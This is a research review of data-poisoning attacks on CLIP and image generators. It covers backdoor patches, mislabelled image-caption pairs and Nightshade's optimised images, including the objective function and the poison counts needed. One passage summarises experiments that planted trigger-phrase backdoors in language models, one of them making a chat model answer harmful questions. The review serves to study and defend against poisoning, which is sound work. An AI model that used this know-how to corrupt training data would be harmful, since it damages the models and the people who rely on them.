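In a backdoor attack, the patch is the only thing the planted photographs reliably share, so the model learns to associate it with their false captions. Carlini and Terzis used a 16-by-16-pixel checkerboard that covered about half a percent of the image. They put it on 300 photographs, 0.01 percent of Conceptual Captions, and the attack succeeded about 50 percent of the time. It used a hundred times as many pairs as the attack on a single photograph, but it could work on any picture carrying the patch.

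The embeddings of two unrelated pictures typically had a similarity of about 0.1. Adding the patch to both raised the similarity to 0.78, about five standard deviations above normal. The model now embedded patched pictures as if they showed much the same thing, whatever else was in them.

Training 32 models for each of three poison rates had taken about 10,000 hours of GPU time, so the researchers used this rise in similarity as a cheaper measure for further tests, with eight models per setting. Some of the results were surprising:

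- With 300 poison pairs, the backdoor was about equally strong whether the training set had 50,000 pairs or 3 million. With 75, it held up to a million pairs but weakened at 2 and 3 million.
- Larger models were easier to poison. Models with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor, those with 5 million learned it only sometimes, and those with 30 million learned it every time.
- A patch of 2 by 2 pixels did not work, but one of 4 by 4 already had some effect.

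The result for model size is the most worrying, because even the largest of these models is small by current standards. A small network may lack the capacity to learn a rare pattern along with everything else. The researchers lacked the resources to test larger models or datasets, so we can only guess that the trend continues.

The backdoor was less consistent than the attack on a single photograph in that the full CLIP model sometimes responded to the patch when a classifier trained on its image embeddings did not. Training a new model on a poisoned encoder can therefore sometimes remove a backdoor's effect. Carlini and Terzis do not explain why the two differed in their response to the patch.

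### From 50 percent to 100

Huang and colleagues repeated the patch attack at the same poison rate and reported a success rate of 100 percent, double the earlier figure. The two experiments differed in several ways:

| | Carlini and Terzis | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 3 million | 2.3 million, because many links had expired |
| Patched pairs | 300 | About 230 |
| False captions | Existing captions that named the target class | Sentences built from a template |
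| Target class | Chosen at random | Always "banana" |
| Models for this setting | 32 | Apparently one |
| Success rate | About 50% | 100% |

The captions may account for much of the gap. Huang and colleagues trained the model on patched pictures with captions such as "a photo of a banana", then tested it with prompts of the same kind. Carlini and Terzis avoided those sentences in their backdoor experiment, so their model had to transfer the association from ordinary captions to the test prompts. The choice of "banana" could also matter. Huang and colleagues chose it because it is an ImageNet category that appears often in Conceptual Captions, whereas the model may have learned a random category poorly. They also used a different optimiser, the procedure that uses errors to update the model, with a higher learning rate. Nobody has changed these factors one at a time, so it is unclear how much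 each contributed.

Judging by the computing time that Huang and colleagues report, they trained one model for each attack and type of encoder. A single successful run shows that an attack can work almost perfectly, but not how often it would if they repeated the training with different random choices.

All the figures so far are for ResNet-50, an older type of image encoder. For a vision transformer, the type in most current systems, Huang and colleagues used ten times as many patched pairs, and the attack succeeded 99.8 percent of the time. They had searched roughly for the lowest poison rate that worked well, so the transformer was probably harder to poison with the patch. Success with other triggers varied widely. Slightly warping the whole picture worked 83.8 percent of the time with ResNet-50 but only 12.2 percent with the transformer, at the same poison rate. On the larger Conceptual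 12M dataset, the patch again succeeded 100 percent of the time, at a poison rate of 0.01 percent.

Huang and colleagues also report 100 percent success for the attack on a single photograph, but they gave that photograph about 230 false captions, more than seventy times as many as the three that Carlini and Terzis used. The percentage means only that one attempt worked, although the attack succeeded in all four combinations of dataset and encoder that they tried.

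All these models were weak. The poisoned ResNet-50 models classified about 17 percent of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 76.4 percent for Jia and colleagues' model. A stronger model might be less affected by a false pair because it recognises the photograph more reliably, or it might memorise the pair more easily because it is larger. These experiments cannot show which effect would be larger.

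### Sheep that find aeroplanes

An image search engine built on CLIP ranks pictures by how close their embeddings are to the embedding of the user's text. Yang and colleagues tried to make descriptions of sheep return pictures of aeroplanes.

The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's trained CLIP model on about 160,000 image-caption pairs. In 125 of these, or 0.08 percent, they matched a caption about sheep with a picture of an aeroplane. They then tested the model on sheep captions and aeroplane pictures it had not seen in training, so memorising the planted pairs would not have been enough for the attack to succeed.

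After the attack, an aeroplane appeared among the first ten results for 93.6 percent of the sheep captions, compared with 20 percent of randomly chosen captions, the study's baseline. The highest-ranked aeroplane was in about second place on average, compared with 51st for the baseline. Ordinary searches still returned the right picture in the first ten results 96.8 percent of the time, down from 97.1 percent before the attack.

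A second test used the larger COCO dataset, where the goal was to make boat captions retrieve pictures of dogs. The attack was less effective, despite a higher poison rate of 0.24 percent. A dog appeared in the first ten results for about half the boat captions, although the test collection was also much larger, at 3,900 pictures.

The low poison rate makes the sheep attack look more efficient than it was. The part of the training set with category labels contained only about 125 original sheep captions, as many as the researchers planted. The unlabelled part probably had some more, but the original sheep captions clearly didn't outnumber the false ones by nearly a thousand to one.

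The researchers then tried the attack on every combination of 20 categories. Most worked, but it was harder to make descriptions of other things bring up pictures of people. Yang and colleagues note that people also appear in many pictures from other categories, such as a chair with a family sitting around it. These pictures have accurate captions about people, so many more correct pairs counteracted the attack than just those labeled as people.

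To find out which encoder learned the false association, the researchers froze one at a time, so that fine-tuning could change only the other. These are averages over five runs:

| Encoders that training could change | Aeroplane ranked first | Aeroplane in first ten | Average rank of the highest aeroplane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 20.8% | 95.8% | 2.4 |
| Image only | 13.0% | 95.5% | 2.8 |
| Text only | 25.1% | 88.3% | 3.8 |
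| Neither | 0% | 1.9% | 83.6 |

Either encoder could learn the association alone. Training only the image encoder could move aeroplane pictures toward the word "sheep", and training only the text encoder could move descriptions of sheep toward aeroplane pictures. Training only the text encoder made an aeroplane rank first more often, but training only the image encoder gave aeroplanes a better average rank.

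It is less clear which encoder changes more when both are trained. Yang and colleagues compared the embeddings from clean and poisoned models, and in their main figure the image embeddings appear to have moved further. When they repeated the experiment five times, however, the text embeddings moved slightly further, by an average distance of 0.103 against 0.094 for images. With only one caption per picture, the image embeddings again moved slightly further. The safest reading is that both moved by similar amounts. This is plausible because the attack varied the pictures as well as the captions, so no single embedding was easier to move than all the others.

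### What a generator would inherit

Three false captions can move one photograph's embedding in CLIP, but this is weak evidence about text-to-image models, because a generator that reuses only CLIP's text encoder never uses that embedding. The sheep experiment is more relevant because it shows that false pairs can change the text encoder.

A corrupted text encoder can make a generator draw the wrong thing. In an example from *Tuning Just Enough* (Chen, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), Stable Diffusion 1.5 draws a bird when the prompt "A dog on the bench" contains a Cyrillic "о", which looks the same as the Latin letter. The method trains the text encoder to give prompts with this trigger the embedding of a different prompt. It uses no captioned images, so the example does not show that false captions would have the same effect.

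The order of training also matters. In the attack that Chen and colleagues study, someone swaps in a corrupted encoder after the generator has learned what each embedding means. A developer who trains a new generator usually starts with a finished text encoder and keeps it fixed, as Spingarn and colleagues note. If false captions had already moved "sheep" toward aeroplanes in that encoder, the generator would still be trained on that embedding with correct pictures of sheep. It would probably learn to draw sheep from it, provided that the encoder still gave "sheep" and "aeroplane" different embeddings. A poisoned CLIP model is therefore most dangerous to a generator if it replaces the original encoder after the generator is trained, or if it gives two words nearly identical embeddings.

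Vision-language models (VLMs) may be more exposed to the attack on a single photograph. Their developers also train new parts on top of the image encoder, but correct captions for other pictures may not repair the embedding of a photograph that never appears in that training. Carlini and Terzis trained a simple classifier on top of a poisoned encoder with correct labels, and it still misclassified the targeted photograph. A VLM such as LLaVA differs somewhat from that classifier because it uses a grid of features from inside the encoder, which the contrastive loss does not compare directly with captions. None of these studies trained a VLM or a generator on an encoder poisoned with false captions, so neither prediction has been tested directly.

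Using several text encoders is not a reliable defence, though it might dilute an error in one of them. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier attack on FLUX that made it draw a cat instead of a dog by altering only one of its two encoders. They also planted backdoors in Stable Diffusion 3 by training fewer than 0.2 percent as many parameters as its text encoders contain. Removing CLIP, as FLUX.2 does, prevents attacks through it, but the generator still learns from captioned images, so false pairs can enter its training data directly.

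## How mislabelled images change what an image generator draws

An attacker can corrupt a text-to-image model without touching its text encoder by adding mismatched image-caption pairs to the data used to train it to generate images. Shan and colleagues tested the simplest version of this dirty-label attack. To make a model draw cats for "dog", the attacker takes captions that contain the word "dog" and do not mention cats, and pairs them with clear pictures of cats with no dogs in them.

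Mismatched captions are a crude poison, and a developer can catch most of them by checking whether each caption fits its picture. They are still a useful test of how much false labelling a generator can tolerate, because the attacker doesn't alter the images.

Older results suggested that poisoning an image generator would take a great deal of poisoned data. Attacks on image classifiers typically had to poison at least 5 percent of the training set to plant a backdoor, and 20 percent to reduce overall accuracy. One backdoor attack on diffusion models required poisoning half the dataset. Even 1 percent of a billion pairs is ten million, far more than an ordinary attacker could plant. Shan and colleagues argued that these percentages were misleading, because most of the pairs in a large dataset have nothing to do with the concept being attacked, such as dogs.

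### How rare most words are

Shan and colleagues counted nouns in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a 600-million-pair subset of LAION-5B that developers have often used to train image generators. More than 92 percent of the nouns each appeared in less than 0.04 percent of the pairs, or fewer than 240,000. The researchers call this property concept sparsity. "Dog" appeared in about 0.1 percent of the pairs. Words that people use in prompts can also be rare in the captions. Six of ten common words from prompts on Midjourney, a commercial image generator, each appeared in 0.04 percent of the captions or less.

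Counting a single word understates the competition that an attacker faces, since pictures captioned "puppy" also help a model learn what a dog looks like. The researchers therefore made a second count that included every word whose CLIP text embedding was close to that of the original. These are five of the ten Midjourney words:

| Word | Pairs containing the word | Pairs containing the word or a related one |
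|---|---|---|
| portrait | 0.17% | 3.28% |
| dragon | 0.049% | 0.104% |
| sculpture | 0.032% | 0.98% |
| anime | 0.027% | 0.036% |
| alien | 0.0087% | 0.012% |

The words "sculpture" and "anime" are about equally common, but "sculpture" has 27 times as many related image-caption pairs. If related pairs protect a word, "anime" should be much easier to corrupt. The researchers tested this idea on 15 objects of varying rarity. The attack worked better on the rarer ones, and a count that included related words predicted its success much better than a count of the word alone.

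### Poisoning a new generator

For the main experiments, Shan and colleagues attacked 121 concepts (91 objects and 30 art styles). They first trained generators from scratch on a million image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions, which took eight days per model on one high-end GPU. A typical target concept had about 2,260 related clean pairs in this data.

With 500 poison pairs, the attack succeeded 77 percent of the time according to the CLIP classifier and 82 percent according to human raters. With 1,000 pairs, those rates rose to 92 and 98 percent. The poison made up only 0.05 to 0.1 percent of the training data.

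These success rates are higher than the proportions would suggest. Clean related pairs outnumbered the poison by more than four to one with 500 poison pairs and more than two to one with 1,000. A model that simply reproduced this mix would have drawn the wrong thing about 18 percent of the time in the first case and 31 percent in the second. Many of the related pairs don't contain the target word, so the poison was less outnumbered than these ratios suggest. But a word found in 0.1 percent of a million captions still has 1,000 clean pairs of its own, as many as the larger poison dose. The researchers' explanation, that varied clean pairs partly interfere with one another while uniform poison does not, would explain the rest of the difference. The scoring also raises the success rates slightly because it counts any wrong object as a success.

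### Poisoning an update

Few developers train a large generator from scratch for every release, and many continue training an existing model instead. The researchers simulated this with Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd, three generators from 2022 and 2023. Before the attack, these models had learned each target concept from an average of 986,000 clean image-caption pairs.

With 750 poison pairs among 100,000 new ones, the attack succeeded about 85 percent of the time. With 1,000, the success rate passed 90 percent. Sample pictures from Stable Diffusion XL show only weak effects at 500 poison pairs. At 1,000, the prompt "dog" produced a cat and "car" produced a cow.

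The 986,000 old pairs gave so little protection because they were no longer in the training data. The model's weights still reflected what it had learned from them, but each new training step adjusted those weights to fit only the new pairs. A word that appears in 0.1 percent of captions has about 100 clean pairs among 100,000 new ones, so 1,000 poison pairs outnumber them ten to one.

Related words narrow the gap somewhat. The 986,000 related pairs came from a dataset of roughly 600 million, and the same mix would put about 164 of them in an update of 100,000. This estimate makes it possible to compare the two kinds of training:

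| Training | Poison pairs | Share of all pairs | Poison pairs per 100 related clean pairs | Success (CLIP) | Success (people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, 1 million pairs | 500 | 0.05% | 22 | 77% | 82% |
| From scratch, 1 million pairs | 1,000 | 0.1% | 44 | 92% | 98% |
| Update, 100,000 pairs | 750 | 0.7% | about 460 | about 85% | about 85% |
| Update, 100,000 pairs | 1,000 | 1% | about 610 | over 90% | over 90% |

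Earlier training did protect the finished models. To corrupt one, the attacker needed several poison pairs for every related clean pair in the update, whereas one poison pair for every two or three clean ones was enough to corrupt a new model. This comparison is rough because the models also differed in size and design. The size of the update is also uncertain, since Shan and colleagues give it as 100,000 pairs in the main text and 50,000 in an appendix. The smaller figure would double the ratio of poison pairs to related clean pairs in the update.

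The harder part for a real attacker would be getting 1,000 false pairs into an update that small. The researchers drew their clean pairs at random from LAION-5B and added the poison directly. If the poison had to go through the same random draw, an attacker would have to poison about 1 percent of LAION-5B's 5.85 billion pairs, or some 58 million, to expect 1,000 in the sample. A developer who collects new pictures from a few popular sites would be an easier target, but the poison would still have to make up about 1 percent of what the developer kept. Shan and colleagues accept that developers would probably never collect much of the poison an attacker posts online, which is one reason they went on to design altered images that work in much smaller numbers.

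### Why styles are easier to corrupt than objects

The attack worked better on art styles than on objects. Shan and colleagues suggest that this is because a style affects the whole picture, while an object occupies only part of it. Their explanation is plausible because the training loss averages the model's errors over every position in the image, and a caption with the wrong style is misleading at all of them, while one with the wrong object is misleading mainly where the object is.

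Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) provide independent evidence that generators can learn styles from relatively few images. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, they estimated how many training images Stable Diffusion needs before it can recognisably imitate an artist's style or a person's face. The estimates ranged from 112 to 241 images for styles, depending on the model and the set of artists, and from 234 to 527 for faces.

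However, part of the gap in the poisoning results may come from the scoring. The list of styles includes cubism, analytical cubism and synthetic cubism, and a classifier could easily mistake a slightly damaged picture in one of these styles for another, which would count as a successful attack. A damaged picture of a giraffe is less likely to look like another object on the list.

### A fixed number or a fixed share?

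Larger datasets are harder to poison if an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training data, but they may be easier to poison if a fixed number of mismatched pairs is enough, because they include data from more sources that an attacker can reach.

The best evidence that poisoning takes a fixed number of samples comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones trained on proportionally more text, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers planted documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish, to teach the models to write gibberish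 whenever they saw the phrase. The attack failed with 100 of these documents but worked on every size of model with 250. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text.

Unlike the word "dog", a trigger phrase appears in no clean document, so the clean data has no examples to counter what the model learns from the poison. Adding more clean text makes the poison a smaller share of the training data but doesn't add any such examples.

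In one fine-tuning experiment, the same team taught a chat model, Llama 3.1 8B, to answer harmful questions when a trigger was present. The attack worked about equally well whether they mixed in 1,000 or 100,000 harmless examples. But they also included harmful questions without the trigger, which the model was supposed to refuse, and they always used as many of these as poison examples. So the amount of unrelated data varied a hundredfold while the ratio of poison to the most closely related clean data stayed the same. Carlini and Terzis saw something similar in CLIP, where 300 patched pictures planted a backdoor about equally well in small and large datasets.

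For ordinary words, which clean data does contradict, the only direct measurement found that more clean data makes poisoning harder. Shan and colleagues added increasing numbers of related clean pairs to the training data of their from-scratch model and recorded how much poison it took to reach a 90 percent success rate. The required amount rose linearly with the number of related clean pairs. They measured this with their optimised images, which needed about 2 percent as many pairs as the related clean data, but there is no obvious reason why clean data wouldn't also weaken the effect of crude mismatches.

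For an ordinary word in a model trained from scratch, the attacker therefore does need a roughly fixed share of the data. If a dataset grows tenfold and its mix of subjects stays the same, the number of clean dog pictures grows tenfold, and so does the amount of poison needed to overcome them. The required share is small only because dog pictures are a small part of the data.

In the from-scratch experiment, 1,000 crude pairs overcame about 2,260 related clean ones. At the same ratio, an attacker would need more than 400,000 such pairs to corrupt a typical target concept in a new model trained on 600 million pairs, or about 32,000 for a rare word such as "alien". These estimates extrapolate a long way from one small model, so they could easily be several times too high or too low. The experiments showed that 1,000 mislabelled pictures can ruin a common word in a small new model or in a small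 update to a large one, but not that this many would be enough in every generator.

Poisoning a word with little or no clean data should be more like poisoning a trigger phrase. Verma and colleagues found that models trained on billions of pairs could imitate people who appeared in only a few hundred of them. For celebrities in one dataset of 2.3 billion pairs, the estimated threshold for imitation was 364 images per person, or about 0.000016 percent of the dataset. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, trained on a dataset about two and a half times as large, the threshold for the same group was 527 images. Across the four groups of people and artists tested, the threshold rose by 22 to 65 percent, much less than the dataset did. The researchers attribute the rise to a change of text encoder rather than to the larger dataset.

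These figures come from comparing how well already trained models imitated 400 names in each group, not from training models with different numbers of pictures. The content of the pictures also matters. One celebrity, Cacee Cobb, had 706 pictures in the data, well above the threshold, but she was alone in only six of them, and the model imitated her poorly. An attacker can avoid this problem because plain pictures with a single subject are easy to find.

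### Why scattered errors are so much less harmful

Generators can tolerate far more mismatched pairs than these attacks use, as long as the errors are random. Chen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Slight Corruption in Pre-training Data Makes Better Diffusion Models*, trained generators on Conceptual Captions after swapping the captions of randomly chosen pairs. Compared with a model trained on the original data, models with up to 7.5 percent of their captions corrupted drew better and more varied pictures that matched the prompts more closely. With more corruption, the benefit shrank and most measures eventually got worse.

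In a dataset of 3 million pairs, 7.5 percent is more than 200,000 false captions, hundreds of times the 500 that corrupted a chosen word in Shan and colleagues' experiment. But random errors largely cancel out, as they did for the handwritten digits, and more than nine in ten captions that mention a dog still belong to the right picture. The researchers' theoretical analysis suggests that this small share of mismatched captions helps by stopping a model from copying its training pictures too closely.

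Ordinary web data is already noisier than this for some subjects. Verma and colleagues found that, on average, only about 60 percent of the pictures whose captions mentioned a particular person or art style showed that person or style. The models still learned to imitate many of them.

The share of bad data may matter more when the harm is general. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026), language models trained with randomly poisoned text got worse at predicting clean text, and the loss of quality rose as a power of the poisoned share. But each comparison held the total amount of training fixed, so a higher share also meant more poisoned tokens. The experiment does not show which of the two caused the damage.

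### If removing an artist changes nothing

A finding from MIT seems at first to conflict with this. In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) asked how much a generated picture would change if the model had never seen a particular training image, or any of a particular artist's work. Retraining a model for every possible omission would take far too much computation, so they built generators from many small diffusion models, each trained on a different selection of the data, and averaged their predictions. To remove an artist, they switched off every small model that had seen the artist's work and generated the picture again from the same random noise.

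In a generator trained on 1,336 artworks, removing Robert Campin's paintings from the training set clearly changed a generated picture that resembled one of them. In another trained on 50,000 artworks, removing all of Thomas Jones's work left a generated landscape largely the same, even though its closest match was one of his paintings. Across 24 generators, the largest change that any single omission could make to a picture shrank as the training set grew.

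Omissions mattered less in larger datasets even when they made up the same share of the data. The researchers split a set of handwritten digits into 96 parts, so that removing one part always removed about 1 percent of the images. Removing one part had less effect in a set of 8,192 images than in a set of 256. If poison behaved the same way, even a fixed share of it would do less damage as datasets grew.

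Dai and Gifford suspect that removing an artist changes little because other pictures in the data carry the same information. Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, asked whether a model that had never seen David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash* could still produce something like it. Dai called such scenarios speculative, but said that it could if the data contained traces of the painting. Yavuz suggests that parodies of the painting and glimpses of it in other pictures might be enough. There is good reason to think that this redundancy doesn't extend to poison pairs, because only other poison pairs support an attacker's claim that cats are dogs.

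Removing one of 1,000 such pairs would probably change nothing, because the other 999 have the same effect, but removing all 1,000 would remove that effect. Dai and Gifford say that their result concerns single images, people and artists, and that omitting larger groups of influential data can still change what a model draws. They also expect sparse data to remain traceable. Their largest training set had 162,770 images, so applying the conclusion to commercial generators trained on billions is an extrapolation.

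If poisoned training data makes a generator draw cats for "dog", a search for one responsible image-caption pair is likely to fail, because the poisoned pairs cause the change together. An investigator would have to find the group.

### How long the damage lasts

Further training on clean image-caption pairs repairs a poisoned model slowly. Shan and colleagues poisoned Stable Diffusion 2 with 500 of their optimised images, then trained it on another 200,000 clean pairs. The attack still succeeded 84 percent of the time.

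Much of this happens because the affected word is rare. A word that appears in 0.1 percent of captions appears in only about 200 of 200,000 random pairs, so the model saw few correct examples of the word it had learned wrongly. A developer who knew which word was affected could add thousands of correctly captioned pictures of it, which would probably work much faster, but the experiment did not test this.

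Souly and colleagues also found that training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor in a language model. How quickly it weakened depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data, even when every version of the attack had worked almost perfectly at the start, but they had too few cases to say why.

### Prompts in other languages

Shan and colleagues wrote their poison in English and tested it with English prompts. Kakebayashi and Mori tested whether English poison also affects people who write prompts in other languages, in *Why Do Non-English Languages Exhibit Higher Vulnerability to Data Poisoning Attacks*, a 2026 poster for the NDSS security conference. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 and Stable Diffusion XL on 100,000 clean pairs and up to 1,000 poison pairs, with four false associations: dog to cat, airplane to car, cat to horse, and panda to sheep. They then translated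 the test prompts into nine other languages.

On Stable Diffusion 2, the attack worked better in all nine other languages than in English. With 250 poison pairs, it already succeeded more than half the time in Indonesian and Japanese. On Stable Diffusion XL, Portuguese and Spanish were close to English, but Indonesian, Japanese and Turkish were again much more vulnerable.

The attack's success correlated strongly (r = 0.858) with a language's distance from English, measured by grammar, geography and ancestry. It had no significant correlation with the number of training pairs in the language, although concept sparsity suggests that the attack should work better in languages with fewer captions. Nine languages are very few for this kind of analysis, though, so a real effect of the amount of data could easily have gone unnoticed.

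The researchers' explanation is that the text encoders, which were trained mostly on English, represent languages distant from English badly. When they plotted the embeddings of their prompts, "dog" in French or German landed near "dog" in English, while the Indonesian, Japanese and Turkish prompts formed separate clusters. The poisoning changed only the part of the model that draws, so the encoder's embeddings stayed the same. Poisoning may break the link between an Indonesian prompt and pictures of dogs more easily because that link was already weak.

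An experiment with the encoder supports this better than the correlation does. The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 2 on a million extra pairs in Indonesian and a million in Japanese, then repeated the attack with 100 poison pairs. When they updated only the text encoder, the attack's success rate fell from 29.8 to 0.8 percent in Indonesian and from 24.9 to 1.2 percent in Japanese. The rate for English was 0.8 percent. Updating only the drawing part lowered the Indonesian rate only to 15.6 percent.

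Some of this improvement may have little to do with poison, because a generator that handles Indonesian poorly will sometimes draw the wrong animal even without poison, and better training would reduce those errors too. Kakebayashi and Mori excluded the combinations of word and language that the clean models could not draw, which limits the problem but may not remove it. The extra training made English pictures slightly worse by one standard measure of image quality, and a developer would have to repeat it for every language that needs protection.

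## Poisoned images that still appear to match their captions

Shan and colleagues designed Nightshade to hide the mismatch between image and caption, because crude mismatches are easy to catch. The attacker starts with a real photograph of a dog and a true caption, then alters the photograph so slightly that people still see a dog, but a generator learns from it much as it would from a picture of a cat.

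A poisoned image can still appear to match its caption because a person checking the data looks at the pixels, while generators such as Stable Diffusion compute their training loss from a compressed grid of numbers that an image encoder makes from those pixels. An attacker can choose tiny pixel changes that shift this grid a long way.

### Making the altered pictures

The attacker starts with real, correctly captioned pictures of dogs and looks for the captions whose embeddings are closest to that of the word "dog". This favours captions that are mainly about a dog over those that mention one in passing. The attacker then picks at random among the best captions, so that a defender can't repeat the selection and find the same pictures.

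Next, the attacker has an open text-to-image model draw "a photo of a cat" many times. Each of these generated cats, called anchor images, serves as the goal for one dog photograph. An optimisation program then searches for the change to the photograph that minimises

$$\lVert F(x+\delta)-F(x^{a})\rVert_2^2+\alpha\,\max\big(\lVert\delta\rVert_{\text{LPIPS}}-p,\ 0\big)$$

Here x is the dog photograph, δ is the change to its pixels, x^a is the anchor cat and F is the image encoder. The squared term measures the distance between the encodings of the altered dog and the cat. LPIPS is a standard estimate of how different two pictures look to a person, and p is the largest difference the attacker will accept. The second term is zero until the difference exceeds p, so up to that point the search only moves the dog's encoding toward the cat's. Beyond p, the term grows, and α sets how strongly it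 pushes the altered picture back toward the original.

The caption stays as it was. Each picture took about a minute and a half to make on one GPU.

### Why about a hundred images can be enough

Shan and colleagues tested these images on the same four generators as their crude mismatches, one trained from scratch and three given a small update. About 100 altered images were enough to corrupt a concept, less than a fifth of the number the crude attack needed. The success rate was 70 to 80 percent with 50 images and above 84 percent with 200. The wording of the prompt made little difference. In Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), 200 images gave a success rate of about 90 percent whether the prompt was "a photo of a dog", "back view of a dog" or "a blue dog".

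Smaller doses did damage that the success rate doesn't measure, such as a dog that counted as correct but had six legs. With 25 altered images, many generated pictures still showed the right object, but people judged only 40 percent of those usable. With 50 altered images, this fell to 20 percent.

The researchers give the same explanation as for crude mismatches, that consistent poison outweighs clean pictures whose varied updates partly interfere with one another. Nightshade makes the poison even more consistent because the altered pictures all have captions about the same thing and all push the model toward the same kind of cat. Because a generator made the anchors, they are also close to what such a model already represents as a typical cat.

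Consistency probably doesn't explain the whole effect. Poison equal to about 2 percent of the related clean data was enough, so if the effects of individual pairs added up, each poison pair would need to have about 50 times the effect of a clean one. Consistency alone could produce that ratio only if the effects of the clean pairs almost completely cancelled out. The size of the error probably matters too, since a model that already draws dogs well learns little from another clean dog picture, while a poison pair produces a large error. Also, not all of the related clean pairs contain the word "dog".

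Nightshade's advantage over crude mismatches probably comes from its choice of captions and anchors rather than from hiding the mismatch. When the researchers adapted Glaze, an earlier tool that alters artworks to stop people from copying an artist's style, they needed about 800 images, roughly as many as for the crude attack. Ding, Li and colleagues (2024) compared hidden and visible poison more directly in *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, attacking 100 concepts at once with 40 images for each. After poisoning with generated pictures of the wrong object, 64 percent of the model's pictures of the attacked concepts still matched the prompt, compared with 81 percent after poisoning with real pictures altered toward those wrong objects. Disguising the mismatch therefore seems to weaken the poison somewhat.

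The figure of 100 images, like the results for crude mismatches, comes from a small new model and small updates to larger ones. If the 2 percent rule held for a generator trained from scratch on 600 million pairs, an attacker would need about 20,000 altered images for a typical target concept and about 1,400 for a rare one such as "alien". That is less than a twentieth of what the crude attack would need by the same kind of estimate, but still a lot to get into one dataset. The rule is only approximate. It gives 45 images for the small model's typical 2,260 related pairs. About 50 images succeeded 70 to 80 percent of the time, below the 90 percent threshold the researchers used to derive the rule.

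### When the attacker has the wrong encoder

The optimisation needs a copy of an image encoder, and a company may not publish the one it uses. Shan and colleagues therefore made poison with each of their four generators and tested it on the other three, using 200 images each time. Success rates ranged from 72 to 90 percent, compared with 87 to 96 percent when the attacker's model matched the target. Poison made with SDXL transferred best, at 85 percent or more. The researchers suspect that a better generator extracts more general image features, so changes aimed at its encoder also work on others.

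All four designs date from 2023 or earlier. Based on the results, a secret encoder probably offers little protection if it resembles the public ones, but the results can't show how well the same images would poison a generator released in 2026.

### Damage to neighbouring words

If the attack affected only the word "dog", a company could work around it by replacing "dog" in prompts with "big puppy". To see whether this would help, the researchers poisoned single concepts in SDXL and tested about 2,000 others, which they sorted by how far their text embeddings were from the poisoned concept's. When they had counted related words earlier, they included anything closer than 4.8.

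| Distance from the poisoned concept | Concepts in this range | Success with 100 images | Success with 200 images | Success with 300 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

Poisoning "dog" also spoils images generated for "puppy", "husky" and "hound". On average, 100 poisoned images aimed at one concept also ruined most generated pictures of 18 other concepts. The bottom row shows no real damage, since clean generators score up to 8 percent on this measure. A single attack left most of the vocabulary undamaged.

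Poisoning one word also affects related words because similar words have similar embeddings, and the layers that turn an embedding into a picture respond to similar inputs in similar ways. This similarity usually helps, because a model trained on few images of huskies can use what it learned from other dogs. After poisoning, the model extends the false association in the same way.

Poisoning a phrase can also corrupt prompts whose embeddings are far from it. The phrase "fantasy art" is far from the name of Michael Whelan, a well-known fantasy painter, but poisoning it also corrupted "a painting by Michael Whelan". Prompts for Van Gogh's style still worked. In a larger test with 195 artists and 28 styles, poisoning a style with 200 altered images made at least 91 percent of pictures fail when the prompt named only an artist who worked in that style. An artist's name and style presumably appear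 with the same kinds of pictures in the original training data, so the model has linked them even though the words are unrelated.

Separate attacks can also combine. The researchers poisoned "dog" with images of cats and "fantasy art" with impressionist images in the same model, using 100 images for each. A prompt containing both terms produced a cat in a roughly impressionist style.

### When hundreds of concepts go wrong

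Attacking enough separate concepts ruined the whole generator. Shan and colleagues poisoned randomly chosen nouns with 100 images each, then tested SDXL on 20,000 general prompts. They measured the average alignment score between pictures and their prompts, and FID, a distance between generated and real pictures (lower is better).

| Poisoned concepts | Altered images | Alignment score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
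| 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 15.0 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.27 | 28.5 |
| 250 | 25,000 | 0.24 | 39.6 |
| 500 | 50,000 | 0.21 | 47.4 |
| A model that outputs random noise | | 0.20 | 49.4 |

With 250 poisoned concepts, SDXL scored worse on both measures than an image generator from 2017. It also produced incoherent images for "a person", "a painting" and "seashell", prompts that the attack had not targeted.

Although these attacks used only 100 altered images per concept, the totals were large. The update contained only 50,000 to 100,000 clean pairs, so the 25,000 altered images in the 250-concept attack made up between a fifth and a third of the training data. That much bad data of any kind could be expected to cause problems. The result for the model trained from scratch is more surprising. It took 500 poisoned concepts to do similar damage, but those 50,000 altered images were only about 5 percent of the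 model's training data.

### Training as the matching of two graphs

Ding and colleagues, four of whom also worked on Nightshade, tried to explain the collapse by analyzing cross-attention, the part of the generator that links words to regions of a picture. They treat its training, in simplified form, as a problem of matching two graphs (networks of connected points).

In one graph, each point is a text embedding, and the connection between two points records how similar the texts are. The other graph does the same for images. During training, the model must learn to match each text to its image point. The image-text pairs in the training data are known matches, and the model must infer the rest from the structure around them. If "dog" and "puppy" are close together in the text graph, their pictures should be close in the image graph.

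The researchers then define a number, the alignment difficulty, for how hard a set of N training pairs makes this task:

$$AD=\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i}D(x_i,y_i)+\frac{1-\lambda}{N^2}\sum_{i,k}\big|D_{\text{img}}(x_i,x_k)-D_{\text{txt}}(y_i,y_k)\big|$$

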